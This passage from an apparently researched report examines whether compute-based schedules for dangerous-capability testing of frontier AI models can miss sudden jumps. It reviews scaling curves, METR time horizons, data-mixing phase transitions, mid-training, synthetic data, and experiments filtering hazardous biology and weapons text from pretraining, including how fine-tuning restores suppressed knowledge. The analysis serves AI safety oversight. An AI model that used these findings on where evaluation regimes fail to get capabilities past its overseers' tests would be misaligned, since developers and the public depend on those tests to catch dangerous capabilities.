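Some of the irregularity also comes from the way researchers run the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both the earlier study and another one. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction as models improved in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend was clearer in the other study, which covered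 a wider range. A company that calibrates a buffer on its last two or three frontier models also has a narrow range.

The 39% figure describes ordinary benchmarks, and the models in the second study had at most a billion parameters, so it would be a mistake to treat the figure as the probability that a dangerous capability is predictable in a frontier model. Lourie and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that investigators have to establish predictable scaling for a given task in their own setting before they rely on it. According to the literature review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

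Loss and capability also diverged at the frontier late in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, broke from their earlier trend, while two broad indexes of model capability did not. To explain the gap, METR, which had described the break as an acceleration, hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the pieces of text they write on the way to an answer. Its note had received less review than its usual research.

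The hypothesis is plausible because loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas its score on a hard problem may depend on whether thousands of tokens add up to a solution. In this instance, a company that timed its tests by loss would have tested earlier than the capability indexes warranted, which is safer than testing too late. If training improved a model's use of long outputs without changing its loss, the company would test too late.

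### How training data moves the curve

Researchers have found one condition under which loss predicts task performance quite well, namely that the training data stays the same. The main evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained two kinds of small model with very different designs: Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model. They trained each on several bodies of text, added published models by other groups, and collected more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two were related by a curve of the form

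L_test ≈ B·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are irreducible losses and B and κ are constants that set the steepness and shape of the curve.

The researchers then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Models stayed on the curve when the researchers changed the model size, the context length (how much text the model reads at once) or the optimizer settings. Changing the tokenizer, or even switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba, moved them only slightly. New training data put them on a different curve. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile dataset shifted the curve a little.

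Their results for three Llama models show how large the shift can be. All three had 417 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens, so their training compute was practically equal. The table gives each model's loss (lower is better) on general text, averaged over five collections, and on the correct answers to three tests: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects; HellaSwag, which tests predicting how everyday scenes continue; and PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

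| Training data | General text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

A developer who calculated effective compute from loss on general text would rate the first two models as equal. But their losses on MMLU differ by 3.09, which means the model trained on educational pages gave the correct answers about 22 times as much probability per token as the other model did, on a geometric average. It did slightly worse than the C4 model on HellaSwag and PIQA. The Pile model had the lowest loss on general text, and so the highest effective compute by this measure, but it did worst on both of those tests.

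The training data also affects how steeply a skill improves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained slightly smaller Llama models, with 365 million parameters, on the same datasets. The larger models took about 14% more compute, and their average loss on general text was 0.09 lower with either FineWeb-Edu or C4. MMLU loss, however, fell by 0.23 with C4 and by 1.28 with FineWeb-Edu, more than five times as much. The Mamba models showed a similar contrast. The steep fall with FineWeb-Edu took only a small fraction of a 4x testing interval.

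These models were tiny, and models this small get few MMLU questions right whatever their training data. Educational pages contain many quizzes, so part of the gap may come from exposure to exam-style text, the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warned about. The tests also did not cover weapons or hacking. But the shift between datasets persisted across all the model sizes and designs in the study, and a buffer has to withstand surprises like this, whose direction is not known in advance.

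How two training datasets compare can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, keeping the models and their test scores the same while changing the text used to measure loss. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to reach much better HellaSwag scores at a worse loss. On CoQA, a reading test, the same switch reversed which dataset appeared better.

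This weakens the case for using one model's results to schedule tests for the next. With a new data mixture, the model may reach the threshold at a higher loss, and therefore sooner, or its capability may rise more steeply between the warning and the threshold. To recalibrate its buffer, a company would have to refit the curve using models trained on the new data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted their curves using 200 to 800 checkpoints per configuration, which is practical for small models. The company would still have to assume that the small models' curve holds for the large one.

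### The frontier record in 2026

The record of the largest models is more reassuring. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. METR runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve for the probability of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

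METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarizes its original results, which showed the time horizon doubling every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

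Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in its own models, with its internal capability index rising at a steady rate. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's accompanying safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

This is evidence against frequent large jumps in general ability. Developers changed their data, architectures and post-training methods many times over these years, and if such changes often caused large jumps, the trend lines would be much more jagged. The record also fits Anthropic's judgment in 2024 that capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale. But both series are aggregates, and they track progress over a period when compute, algorithms and data all changed together. They can't show what happens when a company changes its data and holds effective compute fixed.

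An average over many skills can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. If a hundred skills each switch from absent to present at a different level of effective compute, and those levels are evenly spread, the average rises in nearly a straight line. METR's data partly fits this pattern. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks and failed in every run on another third. The smooth curve through 50% mostly describes how many tasks of a given length the model can do, and gives little information about which ones.

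The measurements are also too imprecise to rule out moderate jumps. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. A model could therefore be at twice the trend value without METR being able to tell. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

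The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of a steadily improving model would rise quickly through this flat region. Current frontier models are already past it in software, but if tasks in another domain have a similar region, a threshold set there could give very little warning.

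Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can check. They cover part of one dangerous domain and leave out biology. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, which is some evidence that capability rises smoothly within domains. But the data for many of those fields was less robust, and the absolute horizons differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

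Progress in different domains seems to speed up at different times, depending on what companies train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and therefore use reinforcement learning heavily. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark whose format had not been a focus of that training, though the short record before reasoning models made a change in trend hard to detect. Performance on work that calls for judgment lags further behind. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. If developers can speed up progress in mathematics by giving models more mathematical tasks to practice on, they could presumably do the same for a dangerous skill, either deliberately or as a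 side effect of training for a legitimate one.

To find out whether a dangerous capability rises smoothly, evaluators have to measure it repeatedly. Google DeepMind assesses biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation separately, regardless of its overall index. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests security-critical domains separately, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Outsiders generally have to plot such results against release dates because they don't know the models' effective compute. A company could plot them against its own effective-compute figures, as long as it started a new curve whenever it made a major change to the training data.

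## What changes in mixture, synthetic text and late-stage data can do

A developer can change its general training data while adding little or no compute. It can give one source a larger share of the text, save selected material for a short final phase of training, or have a model rewrite web pages or generate new ones. Researchers have measured the effects of all these changes, mostly in models much smaller than the ones companies' testing schedules cover. Some of the effects are larger than the effect of a 4x increase in effective compute, the interval between scheduled tests.

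### Giving one source a larger share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a small increase in a source's share of the training text can take a model from learning almost nothing in the source to learning most of it. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. To measure what a model had learned, they gave it the start of a sentence from a biography and checked whether it completed the sentence with the exact fact.

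They first trained models with 70 million parameters on mixtures containing 320,000 biographies. Every run used 32 billion tokens, so training compute was the same throughout.

| Biographies' share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%. The change was even sharper in 410-million-parameter models trained on 1.28 million biographies, which recalled almost none of the facts at a 30% share and about 80% of them at 40%.

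Extra compute did little to make up for a small share of biographies in the training mix. With the share at 20%, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model on 16 times as much text, enough to pass two 4x marks in compute. Recall stayed near zero, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model's capacity as a limited budget. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so a fully trained model uses its capacity wherever that lowers the average most. Let M be the capacity in bits, r the biographies' share, and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity as E + A·M^(−α), where α is now an exponent for model size instead of compute. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the average loss by (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1), and one more bit spent on the biographies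 lowers it by r·p. The model learns the biographies only if

r·p > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because using more capacity for web text brings diminishing returns. A large enough model therefore has capacity left for the biographies. Raising r also favors learning the biographies. The change is sudden because every fact in the biographies is equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same point.

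The account also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of α + 1. Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at varying frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on testing schedules, because it kept both the biographies' share and the compute fixed. The researchers trained 410-million-parameter models with a 20% share of biographies but varied how many different biographies made up that share. The model trained on 800,000 biographies recalled 1.2% of the facts, while the one trained on 720,000 recalled 39.8%, because each biography appeared about 11% more often and that was enough to cross the threshold. Loss on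 educational web text was 2.688 with 800,000 biographies and 2.687 with 720,000. By the formula used earlier, with an exponent of 0.15 and an irreducible loss between 1.7 and 1.9, this difference equals an increase in effective compute of about 1%, so a schedule based on general loss would not have triggered a test.

The transition shows up in validation loss too, so exact-match scoring does not explain these jumps. The uniformity of the data is a better reason for doubt. A company is unlikely to devote a fifth of its training text to one set of near-identical documents, and a real source contains common and rare facts, which would cross their thresholds at different times. Gu and colleagues accept that this could blur the transition for a whole source, but argue that the transition still applies to individual facts and procedures. When they replaced the material on slopes in a mathematics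 collection with clean worked examples, the ability to calculate the slope between two points also appeared suddenly. The models had seen less than 5% of the possible problems, so they had learned a method instead of memorizing answers. A dangerous skill that depended on a few facts or methods of similar rarity could therefore appear quite suddenly, even if knowledge of the surrounding field grew gradually.

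The variety of the training data can matter as well as the frequency of each item. In a small-scale precedent, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on linear regression. Each training sequence contained examples generated by one hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. They varied the number of different rules while keeping the number of sequences fixed. Models trained on few rules behaved as if every new problem followed one of the rules they had already seen. With many rules in training, models could infer new rules almost as well as the best possible method.

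The dividing line fell between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (16,384 and 32,768). Training on more sequences from the same rules moved the models further from the best method for new rules when the number of rules was somewhat below that line, and closer when it was above. Additional compute could therefore help or hurt depending on the number of rules in the data, which a compute count doesn't measure. The experiment is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because at any fixed amount of training, performance changed smoothly with the number of rules. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks and count them.

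### A short final phase of selected data

Skills tend to improve gradually and then level off during general pretraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives scores for 54 checkpoints saved over 4.19 trillion tokens. The model's score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, had made 92% of its total gain by about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the remaining 40% of the compute added only the last 8%. These uneven returns were a reason the developers switched to a more targeted mixture in mid-training.

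The effect of such a switch is easiest to see in models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of general data and then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens. The mid-training mixture favored mathematics, code and question answering, and included instructions and worked reasoning. Since the model's size did not change, mid-training used about 1.7% as much compute as pretraining.

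The table compares the 7B model before and after mid-training with a 32B model that had not yet been mid-trained. Before mid-training, the 32B model had used about 4.3 times as much compute as the 7B model. The last column shows roughly how much extra compute would have produced the same gain, based on that gap and assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

| Group of tests | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | Rough compute-equivalent gain |
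|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 8x |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 6x |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 2.9x |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 1.8x |
| Open-ended questions | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 1.7x |

These estimates are rough because each rests on two models, and the top two figures are extrapolated beyond the larger one. But no extrapolation is needed to show that, in mathematics and code, the small model overtook one trained with about four times as much compute. It remained well behind that model in scientific knowledge.

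A company that counted only FLOP would see an increase of 1.7% and schedule no test. A company that measured performance would see a larger increase, with the size depending on the tests it chose. The geometric mean of the five gains is about 3.3x, which is below a 4x trigger, although the gain in mathematics would exceed a 6x buffer. The model's effective compute would also have grown during the rest of its training, so a performance measurement at the end of the run would probably show that a test was due, but one taken just before mid-training might not.

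Part of the gain may come from lowering the learning rate, which normally accompanies mid-training. Two trial runs by Ettinger and colleagues help separate out the effect of data. Both used 100 billion tokens. The first run's mixture emphasized web text and question answering and left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The second emphasized those three and left out question answering and instructions. The first model scored 27.5 in mathematics and 11.9 in code, and the second scored 60.8 and 35.6 but was 4 to 9 points worse at everything else. So at equal compute, the choice of data changed the mathematics score by 33 points, and an average over all subjects would have shown a smaller difference.

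Smaller amounts of text can also have a clear effect. In a test with only 5 billion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues found that adding synthetic reasoning problems to web text raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points. *PRISM* (2026) reports similar gains for a model with 3 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code raised its average mathematics score from 26.3 to 40.2 and its code score from 1.3 to 9.6. Tripling the amount of text added only two more points in mathematics and slightly lowered the code score. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions, showed no consistent upward trend.

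### Rewritten and generated text

Synthetic data can be new documents or rewritten versions of existing ones, and the evidence for rewriting is much stronger. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on natural web text, rewritten web text, newly generated "textbooks" and mixtures of these. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on textbooks alone gave notably higher loss.

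A fivefold gain is larger than a 4x interval, but a company that tracks loss should detect this kind of gain, because the model would reach its next 4x mark early. Kang and colleagues measured loss across 14 varied domains of English text plus Wikipedia articles, so the improvement was general. A company that used input accounting with an industry-wide efficiency figure would miss most of the gain.

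Benchmark results are less even. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used small models to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists or math problems. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of rewritten and original text, each for about 21 billion tokens, and compared them with a model trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection. The best of these models averaged 17.2 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the DCLM model.

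The gains were concentrated in a few areas. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points. Rewriting them as lists of questions and answers raised the score on ARC, a school science test, by 7.9 points. On HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, the table format scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for ordinary web text. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmark's format. This concern applies particularly to the SQuAD result, because the instruction for making tables also asked for a question and answer about each table.

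The rewriting also did not depend on a strong model. Increasing the rewriting model from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters brought little or no consistent benefit, which suggests that the gain came mainly from the new form of the text rather than from information added by the larger model. Rewriting also took little compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in 612 GPU-days, whereas the main pretraining phase of the 32B Olmo model took roughly 41,000 GPU-days, so counting the compute spent on rewriting would barely raise a company's total.

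Work on biographies suggests that restating facts in a shorter form can help a model learn them. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that contained 10% real Wikipedia biographies. They then added short entries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation, keeping the total share at 10%. When these entries equaled 30% of the original biographies in length, or about 2% of all the training text, the model learned 20 times as many of the facts. A short entry states a fact in fewer tokens, so the fact appears more often in the same amount of text and can cross the threshold for being learned. The researchers would stop a run if general loss rose by 0.05, so this jump came with no improvement in general loss that would have triggered an earlier test.

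Other generated data has been disappointing. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested whether it helps to train a model on artificial patterns, such as nested brackets, before training it on language. At equal compute, this never beat training on natural language alone. When natural text was scarce, even repeating the same text worked better. A company's announcement that it has added synthetic data is therefore weak evidence about whether its model has become more capable, or at what.

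### Whether the jumps carry over to frontier models

In the most direct evidence from a very large model, late-stage data produced no large jump. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tested a short final training phase containing the official training questions for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (competition problems). This phase improved the 8B model's results on held-out questions by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH, but the improvements were negligible for the 405B model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta concluded that the larger model reasoned well enough not to need examples from those tests, and it kept the training questions out of the final data.

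The gain from mid-training also shrank with size in Olmo 3, but less sharply. The 7B model's mathematics score rose by 36 points, while two runs of the 32B model gained 18 and 17. The larger model started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve, but it also recovered a smaller share of the marks it had been losing, 33% to 36% compared with 47% for the 7B. Ettinger and colleagues also list results for K2 V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, whose mathematics score rose from 46.1 to 72.8 during the later stages of training. Those stages used about 18% of its training text, a far larger share than in Olmo 3.

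The evidence is also divided on whether synthetic text helps less as models grow. Kang and colleagues found that the advantage of mixing in synthetic textbooks seemed to shrink with model size, and that larger models tolerated high proportions of synthetic text less well. Niklaus and colleagues found that the average gain from synthetic text stayed at about 5 points for models from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. Neither experiment comes close to frontier scale, and Kang and colleagues call for tests on models with more than 100 billion parameters.

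Familiarity with the test format is a second reason to discount the results from small models. The Llama 3 experiment was prone to this problem because the extra data came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. Such scores can be fragile. When Ettinger and colleagues included the special markers used to format chat conversations in one mid-training trial, the model began printing the markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. They also found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their data, yet removing it slightly improved the score. Developers of another open model had seen the same effect and attributed it to a mismatch between the leaked format and the test's. Removing leaked material lowered scores on some other benchmarks. However, the model trained on the team's final mixture, which excluded this material, still scored higher in mathematics than those trained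 on earlier mixtures, so leakage cannot account for the whole gain.

Fine-tuning both the old and the new model on the type of task in question should reduce the part of a jump that comes from format. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives some idea of how much of the jump may remain. It describes mid-training a recent model, N-3.5 Lightning, on up to 500 billion tokens, partly software-engineering data. On LoCoDiff, which asks a model to reconstruct a file exactly from its edit history, the original model got no files right, while the mid-trained one got 21.5% right after 100 billion tokens and 26.8% after 500 billion. After both versions received identical fine-tuning, the mid-trained one led by only 1 to 7 points on practical programming tasks. The benchmarks differ, so these results don't cleanly show how fine-tuning changed the gap, but they suggest that it can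 supply much of what mid-training would otherwise add.

Some of the data behind the gains in open models also came from stronger models. Olmo's mid-training mixture included worked reasoning generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In small trials, one such dataset raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests. Part of the apparent jump in a small open model is therefore capability transferred from a stronger one. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to copy from, although it can pay experts or collect successful attempts by its own models.

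The remaining objection, that a frontier model's training text already contains most skills, is surely right for school mathematics and probably explains the 405B result, but it is much less convincing for rare, specialized skills. Gu and colleagues' power law implies that a model 100 times as large can learn facts about 200 times as rare, but some facts will still be too rare, and no model of any size can learn from text that is missing altogether. The researchers checked the pattern on real models by asking about facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training text. Within each of three model families, larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects, but every model's accuracy fell beyond some level of obscurity. The researchers could estimate that level even for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Those models are old now, and page views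 are an imperfect measure, but the explanation gives no reason to think the limit disappears at larger scale.

A new mixture is therefore unlikely to double a frontier model's general mathematical ability in the last 2% of training, as one did for a 7B model. But it could still teach the model an obscure laboratory technique or the details of an uncommon industrial control system that the old data rarely mentioned. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, discussed earlier, supports this, since it found that the handicap from missing examples grew as models improved. How much such material adds depends on the subject and on whether the developer had previously filtered it out.

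Developers cannot reliably predict how new data will affect a large model by trying it on small ones, because small models can overstate or understate the effect. The GSM8K examples helped Meta's 8B model but not its 405B model. Gu and colleagues' smallest models learned almost none of the biographies in mixtures from which larger models learned them well, so a developer might dismiss a dataset as useless and then see a large effect in the final model. The best choice of data can also change with data scale. In experiments with 100-million-parameter models, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a broad pool of text worked better at small data scales and a more selective pool worked better at large ones.

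Meta judged the value of small datasets by taking a half-trained 8B model and training it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. At that concentration, even an obscure fact may appear often enough for a small model to learn it. The trial can show that the dataset contains something learnable, but not whether the largest model will learn it when the dataset makes up a much smaller share of the final mixture.

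## What data on a dangerous subject adds to a model

The most direct way to find out how much a dangerous capability depends on particular data is to train one model with that data and one without it. Researchers use the same design and the same amount of text for both models, but replace the material on the dangerous subject with other text in one model's data. Both models use the same compute, so a difference in what they know comes from the data. The same comparison shows what a developer could gain by adding text it had previously left out.

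Some developers leave such text out. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Outsiders rarely learn how much a company removes. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that builds open models, told Fortune that the large companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining. If one of them loosened its filter, or bought a dataset whose hazards the filter did not recognize, it would be training a frontier model on the kind of text that the removal experiment left out.

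### Models trained without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and mid-training used another 50 billion that included extra instructions and specialist material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. A third model had the same pretraining filter, but in mid-training the researchers kept flagged documents that a classifier classed as harmless, which lowered the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

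O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. Experts wrote its questions to be harmless in themselves but close to what someone planning an attack would need to know. The unfiltered model scored just over 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, with 1,076 questions, they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without ever showing it the options together.

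The filtered models did no better than guessing on this second version. Filtering also lowered scores on the stricter multiple-choice version, though by less than the best post-training methods for suppressing knowledge did. It caused no apparent loss outside biology on general tests covering 53 MMLU subjects, physical common sense, everyday scenes and reading comprehension.

Neither way of calculating effective compute would distinguish these models. They used the same training compute, apart from about 0.83% extra to run the classifier, and performed about equally well on general tests. If a developer had trained the filtered model first and the unfiltered one next, the second would have gained hazardous knowledge without an increase in effective compute, so no test would have been due, whether the threshold was a 2x, 4x or 6x increase.

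However, the filter removed about one document in twelve based on keywords, and many of those must have been ordinary biology. So the experiment shows that hazardous knowledge depends on a broad body of text, but not how much a few thousand especially relevant documents contribute. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one had passed 50% on the public test. WMDP tests factual knowledge, and a model could know all the facts and still be a poor guide to laboratory work.

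### A narrower filter at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model, fine-tuned to recognize such information, scored every document, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents. Anthropic described the models' size only as "medium" and did not say what share of the data it had removed.

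The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model's margin over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is much larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Two-thirds of the margin remained, which could mean that the filter missed relevant documents, that harmless science taught the model some of the answers, or that the model was using clues in the options. It is hard to tell because the starting score was so low. Both of Anthropic's models scored below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by picking the longest answer. The experiment is good evidence that removing text on weapons reduces a model's knowledge of weapons, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect would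 be in a strong model.

It also showed how hard it is to tell which documents matter. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of spotting hazardous text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given written instructions, was the most accurate on their labeled examples. Yet when they used it as a second check on the documents that the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspected that real web documents differed too much from the labeled examples, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written. A developer that inspects a new dataset for hazards before training faces the same difficulty, because the documents that look dangerous to a reviewer may not be the ones that teach a model most.

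*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens reduces an unwanted capability as much as removing whole documents, and preserves more of the capabilities developers want to keep. Its experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without the medical tokens would have needed about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered model on medicine. If a developer calculated effective compute on medical text alone, restoring those tokens would carry the model through more than six successive 4x intervals with no additional training compute. This is an extreme case, because few companies would go from almost no text on a subject to all of it, but it gives an idea of how much a model's ability in one domain can change while a general measure stays the same.

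### Putting the knowledge back

A removal experiment compares models trained from scratch. A developer is more likely to add data to an existing model, which may not gain the same amount of knowledge as easily. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the collection of 24,453 hazardous-biology documents from which they had drawn their keywords. Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 training steps.

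The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout. Resistance failed more than ten times sooner in models that had learned the material and then undergone post-training to suppress it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the main suppression method, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and can be recovered with a little fine-tuning, whereas a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it.

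This counts against the most alarming version of a data-driven jump, in which a small batch of specialist text quickly turns an ignorant model into an expert. But the batch was very small, at about 0.06% of the original training. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out around 47 billion tokens, and fine-tuning put back less than 1% of that volume. In its first policy, Anthropic asked what a model could become with 1% of its training budget. For these models, that would be 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as much text as the researchers used. A typical mid-training phase is larger still. Gu and colleagues' earlier finding that a model learns a fact only once it appears often enough also suggests that two passes would have a modest effect and that a richer mixture might have a much larger one.

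O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that the figure of 300 million tokens is very significant. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could probably run a few thousand more, since the whole run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think good data would be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that creating the WMDP questions and collections cost more than $200,000. Neither the computing nor the data would be much of an obstacle for a company with a large research budget.

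Recovery is also hard to measure. In another trial, the researchers rewrote the biology documents to be false and trained the filtered models on them, expecting to reduce the models' knowledge further, but scores often rose. Their most likely explanation is that the biology-like text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. Some of the apparent recovery on a multiple-choice test may therefore be familiarity with the vocabulary.

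A model can also use information it is given in place of knowledge learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models would thus be smaller in a dangerous-capability evaluation that allows web search, at least for information that is easy to find. The researchers point out that the model may add little in such cases, because the person asking could have used the search engine directly. Training data probably makes the most difference for knowledge that is scattered over many obscure sources or missing from the public web because a company bought it or paid experts to write it.

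Developers of biological models have relied on the same kind of omission. Evo 2 is trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary language, and its developers excluded the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses the 7-billion-parameter version as a controlled baseline for judging such exclusions. It sets out to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on the missing sequences, with separate measures of how well it models viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts virulence. The measures need to be separate because a model could get better at predicting the next letter of a viral genome without getting better at predicting what the virus does, and only the second improvement would bring it much closer to a capability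 threshold.

### Hacking without the hacking data

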